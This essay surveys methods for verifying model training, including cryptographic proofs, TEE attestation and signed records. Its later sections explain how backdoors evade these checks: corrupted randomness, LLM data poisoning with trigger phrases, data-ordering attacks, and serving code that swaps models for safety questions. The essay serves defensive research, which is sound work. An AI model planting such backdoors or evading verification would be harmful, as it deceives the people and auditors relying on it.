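The argument already fails for a network with two weights in a row. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a and then by b, and its only training example is x = 1, y = 1. The loss is ½(ab − 1)², and its gradients are (ab − 1)b for a and (ab − 1)a for b. Both are zero at a = b = 0, where the network predicts 0 for every input and the loss is ½. They are also zero wherever ab = 1, for example at (1, 1) and (100, 0.01), where the loss is 0. A zero gradient therefore doesn't show that the loss is low, and there is no single optimum to be close to.

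Regularisation doesn't fix this. At a = b = 0, the loss has a curvature of −1 in one direction, so λ must exceed 1 to make the curvature positive. But with a penalty that large, the best weights are a = b = 0.

Developers usually stop training large models when the computing budget runs out or when results on new data stop improving. This happens long before the gradient reaches zero, so an honest trainer would fail a test that requires a zero gradient. Models with equal loss can also behave differently, so even a proof that a model has the lowest possible loss wouldn't identify it as the one the prescribed training produces.

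The reduction in computation would also largely disappear for language models. Calculating one gradient over the full dataset takes much less computation than training for 1,000 passes, but a language model may read most of its training data only once. Calculating the gradient would then take about as much computation as the training run itself.

### Checking that a model is nearly the best available

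A model can be nearly optimal for its training data and still be poor if that data is unrepresentative. *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) therefore considers a verifier who has a little data from the real population and wants to know whether a model is nearly the best in an agreed class.

Let L(h) be the share of cases that model h gets wrong, and OPT the lowest such share for any model in the class. The verifier should accept h only if L(h) ≤ OPT + ε. An honest prover must be able to convince the verifier with high probability. A dishonest prover, even one with unlimited computing power, must almost always fail to get a worse model accepted.

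Checking a model's error, L(h), is easy, but checking the lowest error in its class, OPT, is much harder. *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML* (Shafer, 2026) gives the example of a seller who asks $1 million for a model with 80% accuracy. The buyer can check the 80% on a few hundred new examples, but these don't show whether another model in the class would reach 95%. If the buyer already knows that the class contains a perfect model, they only have to check that the error is close to zero, which takes about 1/ε² examples regardless of the size of the class.

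The prover can establish a minimum error for every rule in a class by pointing to conflicts in the data. Suppose the class contains only rules that approve every loan applicant with an income above some threshold. If 10% of applicants earn $30,000 and deserve approval, while another 10% earn $50,000 and deserve rejection, every rule gets at least one of these groups wrong and so has an error of at least 10%. The verifier needs only enough examples to confirm the size of the groups. Goldwasser and colleagues call this evidence a certificate of loss.

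For a class that combines many thresholds, learning takes a number of examples proportional to d, a measure of the class's richness, while verification takes a number proportional to √d. When d is a million, the verifier needs roughly a thousand times fewer examples. Shafer explains that the prover describes how the data is distributed, and the verifier tests whether its own sample fits. Without assumptions about the data, the verifier needs at least about √d examples for any class. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes, checking takes almost as many examples as learning.

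*On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (Gur, Jahanara and colleagues, 2024) obtains a larger saving for functions that depend on only k of their input bits. The verifier needs on the order of 2ᵏ examples, regardless of the input's length. But the inputs must be uniformly random, and the prover must be able to look up the correct answer for any input it chooses.

These protocols cover much simpler classes than modern neural networks. The developer of a language model also doesn't know the lowest error its architecture could reach, so even an honest developer couldn't prove that its model comes close to it.

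### Proving a score on the auditor's inputs

For language models, proving a score is more practical than proving how close it is to the best possible one. In *zkLLMPoT*, the auditor chooses an objective, such as the loss on next-token prediction, and a range of acceptable values. The auditor chooses the test sequences after the trainer commits to the weights, so the trainer can't adapt the model to them. The trainer then runs the model on these sequences and proves the result. Because the proof doesn't include the backward pass or optimiser, the computation it requires doesn't depend on the length of the training run.

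For 512 tokens on one A100, the reported proving time is 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for 13 billion. Verification takes less than half a second. Committing to one of the smaller models takes another 138 to 206 seconds, but the trainer only has to do this once.

These proving times are sums of separate measurements made on artificial numbers, and some are interpolated. Nobody timed a complete proof for a real model, and Xia and colleagues say the results cover only the measured operations. A fair assessment of a model would also need far more than one 512-token sequence. At the reported speeds, proving the results for 1,000 such sequences, one at a time, would take 11 to 16 hours for the smaller models.

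The auditor can choose other objectives. The difference in loss between two groups can serve as a fairness test, and an unusually low loss on one document suggests that the model memorised it. A trainer can also prove that fine-tuning improved a model. *zkLLMPoT* cites a case where adapting a model to biomedical text reduced its loss on new biomedical text from 1.32 to 0.99, a difference large enough for such a proof to detect.

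The order of events protects the test only if the trainer cannot predict the auditor's choice. If the auditor picks sequences from a public benchmark, the trainer could have trained on the whole benchmark before committing.

### What the trainer no longer has to show

Despite its name, a *zkLLMPoT* proof doesn't show how the model was trained. A company could copy a competitor's model, or train on forbidden records that might even improve the model's score, then commit to the resulting weights and still produce a valid proof.

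Much less is lost by proving only the result when the objective is strongly convex, because the objective and the committed data determine a single optimum. Models very close to that optimum are nearly identical, whichever algorithm produced them. In the one-weight example, a trainer could solve for 5/3 with algebra and deliver it without taking any gradient steps. The proof would still be valid, and a client who only wanted the best model would have it.

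Some promises, however, concern the procedure. Differentially private training, for example, adds noise that tends to move the model away from the optimum. A proof that the model is close to the optimum can't show that the trainer added this noise, and a very small distance suggests that the trainer added little. Such a proof also can't show compliance with a treaty that limits training computation, because two runs of very different lengths can end at the same weights.

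## Can secure hardware and signed records vouch for the run?

The training program can run inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), where the hardware signs a statement of which program ran and its inputs and outputs. This can cover the whole training procedure, including steps that leave no clear trace in the final weights, such as adding noise for differential privacy. On a single machine, a TEE adds roughly 10% to 25% to the training time, far less than a cryptographic proof would, but the verifier has to trust the chips' makers and anyone with physical access to the machine.

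### How remote attestation works

In remote attestation, a distant verifier obtains and checks the signed statement. *Fortify Your Foundations* (2024) proposed using attestation to tie a dataset's hash to a model's hash, and *Laminator* (2024) built such a system for small models. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to language models, using an NVIDIA H100 GPU and Intel's TDX, which isolates a whole virtual machine from the computer that hosts it.

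1. **Measured start-up.** The host loads a virtual machine containing the training program. Trusted Intel software hashes the contents as it does so, and this hash is the program's measurement.
2. **GPU check.** The GPU supplies its own signed report on its firmware and settings. It also agrees on an encryption key with the virtual machine, so nobody can substitute another GPU later.
3. **Request.** Whoever orders the run sends a fresh random number, which stops the trainer from reusing an old statement.
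4. **Training.** The program hashes the data, architecture and training configuration, trains the model, and hashes the final weights. For fine-tuning, it also hashes the starting model.
5. **Signature.** The processor combines these hashes and the random number with the measurement from step 1. A second protected program checks the result and signs it with a key whose certificate leads back to Intel.
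6. **Verification.** The verifier checks the signature and the random number, then compares every hash with the value it expects.

In the one-weight run, the statement would contain hashes of the example (3, 5), the learning rate 0.1, the starting weight 2 and the final weight 1.7. If the trainer delivers a final weight of 1.5 instead, it won't match the last hash. Rewriting the program to double the learning rate changes the measurement in step 1.

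The verifier doesn't repeat any arithmetic, so rounding differences between GPUs don't matter and the trainer can keep using ordinary floating-point numbers. The data and weights can also stay secret, because the verifier needs only their hashes.

However, the measurement is only a hash, so it doesn't show what the program does. If the program also loads unmeasured scripts from disk, the trainer can put anything in them. Someone therefore has to inspect the source code and confirm that it produces a program with the expected measurement.

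### Data on an untrusted disk

Large training datasets don't fit in protected memory, so they stay on a disk that the host controls. The host could give the program one version of a record to hash and another to train on. Chantasantitam and colleagues prevent this by hashing each record at the moment the program reads it. But the program usually reads records in random order during training, and the result of an ordinary running hash depends on that order.

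They therefore turn each record into a number in a finite field and multiply the numbers together. Suppose three records become 3, 5 and 7 in the field with 101 elements. Their product is 105, which reduces to 4 modulo 101, and the order of multiplication doesn't matter. If the host replaces the second record with one whose number is 6, the product is 126, which reduces to 25. Each number also depends on the record's position in the dataset, so the host can't return record 2 when the program asks for record 1.

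The product doesn't show the order in which training used the records, so that order must be determined by the measured program and a random seed in the hashed configuration.

Hashing record by record adds a lot of time when each record needs little computation. Calculating statistics for BookCorpus, a large collection of books, took 577 minutes with this method and 332 without it. When the dataset fitted in protected memory, hashing it once took three seconds. Training does much more computation per record, and Chantasantitam and colleagues report an overhead below 11% for common operations. Their baseline already ran inside TDX, so these figures exclude the slowdown from the protected environment.

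### Training on confidential GPUs

TEEs used to cover only the main processor, which is far too slow for training large models. Jin and colleagues trained ViT-Large, an image model, entirely inside a TEE, and it took 211 seconds instead of 6.8. Recent NVIDIA GPUs have a confidential mode that extends the protection to the GPU. The system treats only the inside of each chip package as safe, so it encrypts everything that travels between packages.

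*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports training times on eight B200 GPUs in one machine, with confidential mode on and off.

| Model | Ordinary step | Confidential step | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion parameters, 16-bit | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| 43 billion parameters, mixture of experts | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |
| 41 billion parameters, 8-bit | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |

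The two authors attribute the whole increase to encrypted traffic between GPUs, since the matrix products ran at full speed. Both work at Confidential.ai, and I know of no independent repeat of these tests.

An earlier study, *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025), found much larger slowdowns. Training on four GPUs took 8.68 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for the language model GPT-2-XL. Each GPU processed its own examples, and the GPUs then summed their gradients by passing pieces around a ring. With n GPUs, each exchange requires 4(n − 1) encryptions and decryptions per GPU, or 12 for four GPUs. GPT-2-XL needed 142 exchanges per step, or 1,704 operations per GPU, while the image classifier ResNet-50 needed five exchanges, or 60 operations.

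Sending the gradients in fewer, larger bundles reduced GPT-2-XL's slowdown to about threefold. Lee and colleagues had to write their own encryption for the traffic between GPUs because NVIDIA hadn't released a suitable driver. Asad and Grunseid used NVIDIA's encryption, which reduced the bandwidth between GPUs by only about 10% to 18%. Their results are therefore a better guide to current hardware.

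Neither study measured training across several machines. The confidential mode blocks direct transfers between a GPU and the network card, so data has to pass through the main processors at both ends, with extra encryption on the way. A new standard called TDISP should eventually allow protected direct transfers, but the machine Asad and Grunseid tested didn't support it.

The table compares the main methods by order of magnitude. The figures come from different models and machines.

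| Method | Computation or time relative to ordinary training | What the verifier relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential GPUs in one machine | 1.1–1.2× | Chip makers, firmware and physical security |
| Random checks | 1.1–1.4×, sometimes plus the audit | Chance, and often a protected program or an honest committee |
| Rerunning by a second provider | 2–10× | One honest provider |
| Cryptographic proofs of the steps | Hundreds to more than 10,000× | The proof system |

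### What the verifier has to trust

The chain of certificates ends with the manufacturer. Anyone who controls Intel's root key could certify a fake processor, which could then sign a statement for a run that never happened. A government that distrusts the manufacturer's home country will find this hard to accept.

The verifier also relies on the firmware in the processor and GPU, where a flaw could let the host interfere with a run. An attacker could also work out a secret key through a side channel, which is indirect evidence such as timing. A trainer with a stolen signing key can forge records of a whole run as easily as of one step.

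Researchers with physical access to the machine have also broken such protections. Encrypting the links between GPUs protects against someone tapping them, but Chantasantitam and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that tap the memory connections or swap GPUs.

Physical attacks are a greater risk when the trainer owns the hardware. Confidential computing mainly serves customers who rent machines and don't trust the operator. A trainer that rents never touches the chips, so it would need the cloud company's help to attack them physically. A trainer with its own data centre can work on the chips for months without anyone watching. That may not be worthwhile for a lender with a small credit model, but it could be for a state hiding a forbidden training run. The verifier would then need to protect the hardware with inspectors or tamper-evident seals, or insist on a data centre run by someone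 else.

### Signed records and AIBoMGen

A simpler approach, which needs no special hardware, is to sign a record of the run. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists what such a record could contain: the versions of the data and code, the software environment, the hyperparameters, the type of accelerator, and hashes of the logs and the finished model. Including the model's hash prevents anyone from attaching the record to a different model.

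A signature shows who made a claim and that nobody has changed it since, but the claim may still be false. If the trainer signs its own record, the verifier has little more than the trainer's word.

*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) has a trusted platform run the training and sign the record. The trainer uploads a dataset, a model file and settings, but can't run their own code on the platform. A worker program trains the model in an isolated container using a fixed procedure. It then hashes the inputs and outputs, records the software environment, and signs a bill of materials, a standardised list of everything that went into the model. Anyone with the platform's public key can check the signature and compare the hashes with the files they received.

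Producing the record took 0.35 to 0.39 seconds on average, whether the job trained for 13 seconds or 231. These were small jobs on a consumer GPU, and hashing larger files takes longer. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the 15 seconds that Arun and colleagues measured is a more realistic guide, which is still negligible because it is needed only once per run.

The fixed procedure makes the record credible, but it also severely limits what people can train. The platform supports only classification and regression with TensorFlow, on images and tables. A developer who wants to use another framework or a new training method has to wait for the operator to review and add it.

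The verifier must also trust the platform's operator completely, since one key signs every record and no TEE protects the process. A trainer could falsify the record by hiding code in an uploaded model file and escaping from the container. Vandendriessche and colleagues block the known ways of doing this, but describe the platform as a proof of concept that isn't ready for production. The platform also accepts poisoned data as long as the files are valid. They suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back such a platform, and that a TEE could later protect the workers. The trainer would still have to give the platform its data and model, which a company with valuable secrets may refuse to do.

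### From the original data to the model in use

Even a perfect record of training doesn't help a user if the company serves a different model. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* therefore divides the pipeline into six stages and links them with cryptographic commitments. Each stage takes the previous stage's commitment as input, proves that it used the committed data or model, and commits to its own output. For example, the training proof ends with a commitment to the weights, and the proof for each reply starts from that same commitment.

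If a single proof covered the whole pipeline, the company would have to prove the training again for every reply. With separate proofs, it proves the training only once.

| Stage | Working proofs | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | Camera signatures, and proofs that an edited image comes from a signed original | Comparable methods for most other data |
| Selection and processing | Proofs of some operations, such as filtering and sorting tables | A proof of the complete preparation of a training set |
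| Training | Proofs for small networks, such as Kaizen and zkDL | Proofs of full training for large models |
| Evaluation | Proofs of scores on public benchmarks | Practical proofs for large models on full benchmarks |
| Use | Proofs of individual replies, now including those of large language models | A direct link to most training proofs |
| Removal of data | Proofs that a model has "unlearned" particular records | Proof that the company now serves the updated model |

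The framework's designers knew of no complete implementation in 2025. Even when two stages each have a proof, the link between them can fail because the proofs may round the weights differently. The company then needs a further proof that both versions represent the same model. ZkAudit avoids this problem by using compatible proofs for training and inference. Its reported costs range from $108 for a copyright audit to $8,456 for an audit of how the model would have turned out under different conditions.

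Attested hardware makes these links easier, because a TEE can run almost any program. Chantasantitam and colleagues define signed statements for data processing, training, fine-tuning, evaluation, individual replies and quantisation, which rounds a model's weights so that it needs fewer computing resources to run. A verifier can follow the hashes from the training data to the trained model, then to its quantised copy, and then to a reply.

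For the last link, from the certified model to its replies, the server can hash the weights once at start-up and include that hash in the signed statement for every reply, as in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026). The user, or software acting for them, still has to check the statement for each reply that matters. Otherwise the company could run the certified model on one server and answer from another server running a different model.

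## Which faults and backdoors does a valid proof catch, and which does it miss?

A valid proof shows that a committed program, run on committed data and random numbers, produced the delivered weights, so it catches any departure from those commitments. It misses a harmful program, poisoned data or corrupted random numbers if those were what was committed, because a run that follows them exactly is still correct.

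### Faults and methods

The table assumes that the specification fixes everything it should and that each method's trust assumption holds. A dispute requires at least one honest party to rerun the training, and attestation requires that nobody has broken the chip's protections. "Certain" ignores the negligible error of the cryptography.

| Fault | Full cryptographic proof | Sampled replay | Dispute | Checkpoint log | Attestation |
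|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped steps | Certain | Probabilistic, high for many steps | Certain | Probabilistic, and forged logs have passed | Certain |
| Substituted or extra data | Certain | Probabilistic, low if it enters in few steps | Certain | Probabilistic, misses small changes | Certain |
| Altered loss or optimiser | Certain | Probabilistic, high if it affects most steps | Certain | Probabilistic, misses changes within the tolerance | Certain |
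| Omitted privacy noise | Certain if the proof covers the noise | Probabilistic, needs the noise seed | Certain, needs the noise seed | Absent without the noise seed, otherwise probabilistic | Certain |
| Weights edited during training | Certain | Probabilistic, low for a single edit | Certain | Probabilistic, misses edits within the tolerance | Certain |
| Weights edited after training | Certain | Certain with an exact hash | Certain | Certain with an exact hash | Certain |
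| Hardware errors | Certain | Probabilistic | Certain unless both machines make the same error | Probabilistic, large errors only | Absent |

Edits made after training are the easiest for a proof of training to catch, because the verifier only has to hash the delivered weights and compare the result with the last hash in the record. Such edits can be very hard to find by examining the model itself. In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) trained two kinds of image classifier honestly, then changed only the output layer so that a trigger moved images from one class to another. None of the five defences they tried removed the backdoor without making the model unusable, and they conjecture that no practical test can tell an edited model from a clean one.

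The method adds an extra layer before training and merges it into the output layer afterwards. A careless specification might allow this kind of merge without proof, in which case the edit can be made at the same time.

When training adds noise for privacy, a verifier needs the seed that generated the noise to repeat a step, but anyone who learns the seed can subtract the noise. A verifier who replays steps already sees the data, so sharing the seed with it does little harm as long as it keeps the seed secret. With a zero-knowledge proof, as in VeriDP, the trainer can show that it added the noise without revealing the seed to anyone.

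Attestation misses hardware errors because the signed statement only identifies the program that ran, and a chip can load the right program and still miscalculate. A wrong result doesn't satisfy the equations in a cryptographic proof, so an honest trainer with a faulty chip has to repeat the step before finishing the proof. None of these methods can distinguish an accident from sabotage, so a contract with a huge penalty for a single false step would also punish a trainer whose chip failed.

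### When the committed program is harmful

A trainer can also write the cheating into the program. Baker and colleagues give the example of "training" code that overwrites the weights with precomputed values hidden in the "data". In the one-weight model, such a program would set the weight to the next number in the data file, say 4, instead of subtracting 0.1 times the gradient.

Every method in the table accepts this run. The equations hold, a second provider also gets 4, and the chip signs an accurate statement. Liu and Sharma's limit on the length of the training function doesn't rule it out either, because the function is only a few lines long and the finished model is in the data file.

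A trainer could disguise the trick as gradient descent. Suppose the loss is ½(w − t)², where t is a target hidden in the data. The gradient is w − t, so with t = 4 and a learning rate of 0.1, the weight goes from 2 to 2.2, then to 2.38, and approaches 4. The optimiser and the backward pass are standard, so an auditor would have to inspect the loss function to see that the model learns nothing from the examples.

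Somebody therefore has to read the specification, including the code, before a proof about it means much. Baker and colleagues suggest making this easier by requiring the trainer to divide the code into fixed parts:

- The forward pass and loss function turn a batch and the weights into one number.
- The backward pass calculates the gradient of that number.
- The update rule adds a simple function of the current and earlier gradients to the weights. It could have a length limit, such as 10,000 characters.

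The verifier runs each part in isolation and can replace the trainer's backward pass with its own. This rules out copying weights directly from the data. The disguised loss would still fit the structure, so reviewers can focus on the forward pass and the loss. They could use an AI model to inspect the code, or formal verification, which proves mathematically how a program behaves but restricts how developers can write it.

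Reviewing the training code is easier than proving that a program contains no backdoor at all. Baker and colleagues point out that the code only has to behave properly on the batches in this run, so the verifier can ignore what it would do with other inputs. The code that later runs the model needs a stricter review because it could, for example, detect safety questions and pass them to a different, safer model.

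The verifier also can't review the code if the trainer keeps it secret and publishes only a hash. Someone the verifier trusts has to review it instead.

### A backdoor in the random numbers

Even with harmless code and data, a trainer can corrupt the random numbers. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays a provider to train a loan classifier. The provider keeps a secret way to change any application slightly so that the bank approves it, and sells this service to applicants.

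Their main construction applies to random-feature learning, a method that uses one hidden layer. For an input x, each feature is

cos(2π(g·x + b))

Here g is a list of random numbers from a normal distribution, one for each number in the input, and b is a random shift between 0 and 1. The trainer draws g and b for every feature at the start, and training sets only the output weights. The model classifies an input by the sign of the weighted sum of its features.

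A dishonest provider picks a secret key s, a list of numbers, mostly zeros, that is as long as the input. It then draws each g so that g·s is very close to a half-integer, such as 3.5 or −1.5. Adding s to an input shifts every cosine by an odd number of half-turns, which reverses its sign.

| | g·x + b | Feature | g·s | g·(x + s) + b | Feature with the key added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 3.5 | 3.6 | −0.81 |
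| Feature 2 | 0.3 | −0.31 | −1.5 | −1.2 | 0.31 |

If both output weights are 1, the sum changes from 0.5 to −0.5 and the decision flips. The decision also flips with any other output weights, unless the sum is so close to zero that tiny errors matter. The provider can therefore train the output weights on the right data with the prescribed algorithm.

To find the backdoor, an auditor would have to notice that the lists g line up with half-integers along one unknown direction. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can tell the corrupted numbers from honestly generated ones if certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard in the worst case. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers rests on similar assumptions. The result holds even if the auditor has all the weights, the training data and the random numbers.

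A zero-knowledge proof of training doesn't catch a backdoor planted through the random numbers if the trainer chooses those numbers. The trainer can commit to corrupted numbers and train with them as claimed, so the claim is true and the proof is valid. Retraining with a second provider doesn't catch the backdoor either, because the same numbers produce the same weights. Attestation also fails if the program reads the numbers from a file, because it then produces an accurate record of a backdoored run.

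Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a backdoor that a proof would catch. It adds a circuit to any classifier that checks the input for a valid digital signature, and nobody can discover it just by querying the model. Prescribed training on an agreed architecture wouldn't produce this circuit, so the delivered model wouldn't match the proof.

It is less clear how dangerous the random-feature backdoor is in practice. It needs a layer of random numbers that training never changes, but training usually changes every layer of a modern network. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a similar backdoor could survive such training. The key is also easy to steal, because anyone who sees an input before and after the change can recover it by subtracting one from the other.

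A more serious objection to the construction's practical value is that the key may give the provider little that other attackers lack. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that an attacker without the key can efficiently find even stronger ways to mislead the classifier, an observation they credit to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. The construction still shows that a trainer can choose the randomness for its own purposes and produce a valid proof.

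### Building the backdoor in ordinary code

The 2022 paper contained proofs but no working program. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues wrote one in Python, using NumPy and SciPy, for *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026). Their main test used 64 input numbers, 1,200 features and a key with 10 non-zero entries. The backdoored model was 68.8% accurate and a clean one was 68.4% accurate. Adding the real key reversed 86.9% of the backdoored model's predictions, while a fake key reversed 48.9%, about the rate expected by chance.

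In theory, the real key should reverse almost every prediction. It fell short because the program allowed each g·s to differ from its half-integer by up to 0.1. By the paper's bound, the errors of 1,200 features can add up to √1200 × 0.1 ≈ 3.5, enough to outweigh the sum that decides the class. Reducing the permitted error to 0.001 lowered the bound to 0.035. The real key then reversed at least 99.8% of predictions, while the fake key still performed no better than chance.

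Six statistical tests compared the random numbers and the predictions with what a clean model would produce. None showed a significant difference before or after the improvement. Further comparisons at ten settings, with up to 128 input numbers, gave the same result.

This is good evidence that the attack is easy to build, but weaker evidence that the backdoor is hard to find at these sizes. The tests checked for general departures from a normal distribution, directions with unusually large variation, and differences in the model's output. None checked for a direction in which the numbers cluster near half-integers, which is what distinguishes the corrupted draw. A search for such a direction might succeed, since Collins and colleagues acknowledge that the theory guarantees hardness only as the sizes grow, and that they didn't show it applies to keys this small.

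They also left three defences untested: auditors who adapt their queries to earlier answers, further training, and adding noise to the inputs. Using the backdoor repeatedly could also reveal it if the bank keeps its applications, because the same change would appear in otherwise unrelated files.

### Deeper networks

Bogdanov and colleagues extend the idea to deep networks whose first layer is random and fixed, while later layers train normally. The first layer compresses n input numbers into m outputs. The trainer samples this layer together with a secret key of +1s and −1s whose dot product with every row of the layer is almost zero. For example, the row (0.7, −1.2, 0.5) and the key (1, 1, 1) have a dot product of 0.7 − 1.2 + 0.5 = 0, so adding the key to any input leaves that row's output unchanged.

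The holder of the key can therefore change every number in an input with almost no effect on the model's final output. A system that compares images might then treat two different images as the same. As in the earlier construction, only the first layer's random numbers differ from those of an honest run, so a proof that lets the trainer choose them is still valid.

Bogdanov and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions about lattices, nobody without this key can efficiently find inputs that match nearly as closely as the key holder's. In their tests on single layers with 100 inputs and 10 to 30 outputs, the planted key produced an output smaller than 10⁻⁹, while the best result from three algorithms without it was between 0.03 and 0.13.

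When the first layer compresses strongly, even an auditor with unlimited computing power can't reliably detect the corrupted draw. The auditor's possible advantage shrinks roughly in proportion to √(m/n), where n is the number of inputs and m is the number of first-layer outputs. The demonstration network, trained on pictures of clothing, had 784 inputs and 256 first-layer outputs, so √(m/n) is about 0.57. The theorem therefore gives little assurance that the backdoor is hidden in that network, and the paper leaves the exact calculation to future work. The theorem also can't guarantee that keys with outputs below 10⁻⁹ stay hidden from an auditor with unlimited computing power. Efficient tests may still miss them, but nobody has proved this.

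The later layers must also roughly preserve distances, so they can't compress their inputs much. This excludes many ordinary classifiers, whose last layer reduces a long list of features to a few classes. For networks that qualify, a trainer could also use the key legitimately, by revealing it to prove ownership, which is what proof-of-learning was designed to do.

### Poisoned examples in the committed data

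Somebody who plants examples in the training data can backdoor a model even if nobody has tampered with the code or random numbers, and the proof will still be valid. The trainer may not know about the planted examples, since developers collect much of their training text from the public web.

Very few such examples are needed to poison a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. With 250 documents, the backdoor worked at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It didn't work with 100. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made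 up only 0.00016% of the training text.

Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests only when they contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples needed again depended little on the amount of clean data. The pretraining experiments tested only simple behaviours, producing gibberish and switching from English to German, so a subtler backdoor might need more examples.

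### Harm from the order of clean data

An auditor can search the training data for poisoned examples, but a backdoor doesn't always require them. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) planted backdoors using only genuine, correctly labelled examples, by choosing which ones to train on at each step.

For example, in the one-weight model at w = 2, the mislabelled example (3, 1) has a gradient of (6 − 1) × 3 = 15. The genuine example (5, 7) has the same gradient, (10 − 7) × 5 = 15, so either one moves the weight to 0.5. In a large network, a single genuine example will rarely match so well, so the attacker tries different sets of genuine examples until their combined gradient is close to that of a poisoned batch.

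On CIFAR-10, the trigger worked 91% of the time on average when the attacker could see the model, and 68% when the attacker had to use a substitute model. Results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 13 and 19 percentage points. When the attacker poisoned the data directly, the trigger worked 99% of the time.

The order of the training data can harm a model even if the model sees each example exactly once per pass. Rearranging examples between batches reduced a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from about 90% to between 26% and 31%. Changing only the order of whole batches reduced it to 78–80%. Such a loss is easy to notice, but a backdoor may barely change ordinary accuracy. If the specification doesn't fix the order, the trainer can commit to a harmful order and prove that it followed that order.

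### Taking the random numbers out of the trainer's hands

Goldwasser and colleagues consider three ways to prevent corrupted randomness. The verifier can supply the random numbers, the trainer can prove that it drew them properly, or several servers can generate them jointly.

If the verifier supplies the random numbers directly, it could plant a backdoor itself. A bank verifying its own classifier has no reason to do this, but a rival state acting as verifier might. It is safer for the prover and verifier to generate a short seed together and use a public algorithm to turn it into every random number the training run needs.

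For example, the trainer commits to a secret digit, say 7, and the verifier answers with 5. The seed is the last digit of their sum, 2, though real seeds are much longer. The trainer can't change its 7 after seeing the 5, and the verifier picked 5 without knowing the 7, so neither can control the result. With more participants, one honest participant is enough to prevent the others from controlling it. As with random spot checks, the verifier has to treat abandoned runs as failures.

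This method also works for privacy noise. The seed for the initial weights can be public, but anyone who knows the seed for the noise can subtract the noise. The trainer therefore proves in zero-knowledge that it used the right seed, without revealing the 7 that the verifier would need to work out the seed.

Statistical tests can't prove that a trainer drew the numbers properly, because corrupted numbers pass them. The trainer has to show that the numbers came from a seed it had little or no freedom to choose. A little freedom isn't enough to plant the backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues. Suppose a trainer picks a key in advance and tries seeds until all 256 rows of the demonstration network nearly cancel it. A random row's product with the key falls within 0.15 standard deviations of zero about 12% of the time, so the probability that all 256 do is about 10⁻²³⁶. Strongly compressing layers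 contain such keys even after an honest draw, but nobody can find them efficiently.

The trainer should still have no choice of seed at all, because trying many seeds can reverse individual predictions, as Tan and colleagues found.

Shared randomness doesn't remove a backdoor that a fine-tuning run inherits from its starting model. Goldwasser and colleagues also point out that verified training suits clients who know exactly which algorithm they want and lack only the computing power to run it. A client who hires a provider for its expertise lets the provider design the training method, and may not be able to recognise a harmful one.

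### Fixing the order after the data

The same seed can determine the order of the data, but the trainer must commit to the dataset before anyone draws the seed. Otherwise the trainer could arrange the examples so that the shuffle puts them in a harmful order. The proof should also show that each example appears the prescribed number of times.

These rules defeat the attack by Shumailov and colleagues, because the attacker can no longer pick a batch to suit the current weights. According to Baker and colleagues, a random order breaks any attack that depends on a carefully arranged one. They also discuss artificial examples that would push the weights in the same direction whatever their order. Nobody knows how to construct these, but a verifier could check for them by looking for many suspiciously similar gradients.

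Some forms of reinforcement learning can't use a random data order because the model generates its own training data during the run. Requiring a random order also limits developers who want to move from easy to difficult material. In both cases, the specification needs a rule for producing or ordering the data, and reviewers have to check whether a trainer could abuse the rule.

Random order is no defence against poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues placed theirs at random in the pretraining data, and the backdoor still worked.

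### Auditing the data

An auditor can look for poisoned examples in the committed data, but finding a few among millions is difficult. The poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used averaged 1,680 tokens. If ordinary documents are about as long, their 13-billion-parameter model was trained on roughly 155 million documents. An auditor would have to read about 430,000 of these, chosen at random, for an even chance of seeing one of the 250 poisoned ones, and would also have to recognise it.

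Software can examine every document. Baker and colleagues suggest checking whether word frequencies look normal, measuring how well an existing model predicts the text, or using an AI model to flag anything suspicious. These checks should easily find long passages of gibberish, but they are less likely to find a normal-looking document that teaches an unwanted association.

Developers can also trace each document to its source, which helps against a trainer who secretly adds material. But the source of a poisoned document may be a web page that an attacker published. Baker and colleagues suggest using only older public data, so that an attack would have to start years in advance. A model trained this way would know less about recent events.

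Auditors can continue examining the committed data after training starts. If it is stored safely, they can re-examine it when better methods appear or someone discovers a trigger. The commitment stops the trainer from removing the evidence, although the discovery may come too late to prevent harm. If the data is secret, the auditor needs access inside protected hardware or a separate proof that the data passed an agreed check.

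### Treating the finished model

Developers can try to weaken a backdoor without finding it, for example by continuing to train the model on clean data. Souly and colleagues did this for at least 1,700 steps after planting the language-switching backdoor. The backdoor gradually became less reliable, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the batches. They had too few cases to identify a pattern, so developers can't yet calculate how much clean training is enough.

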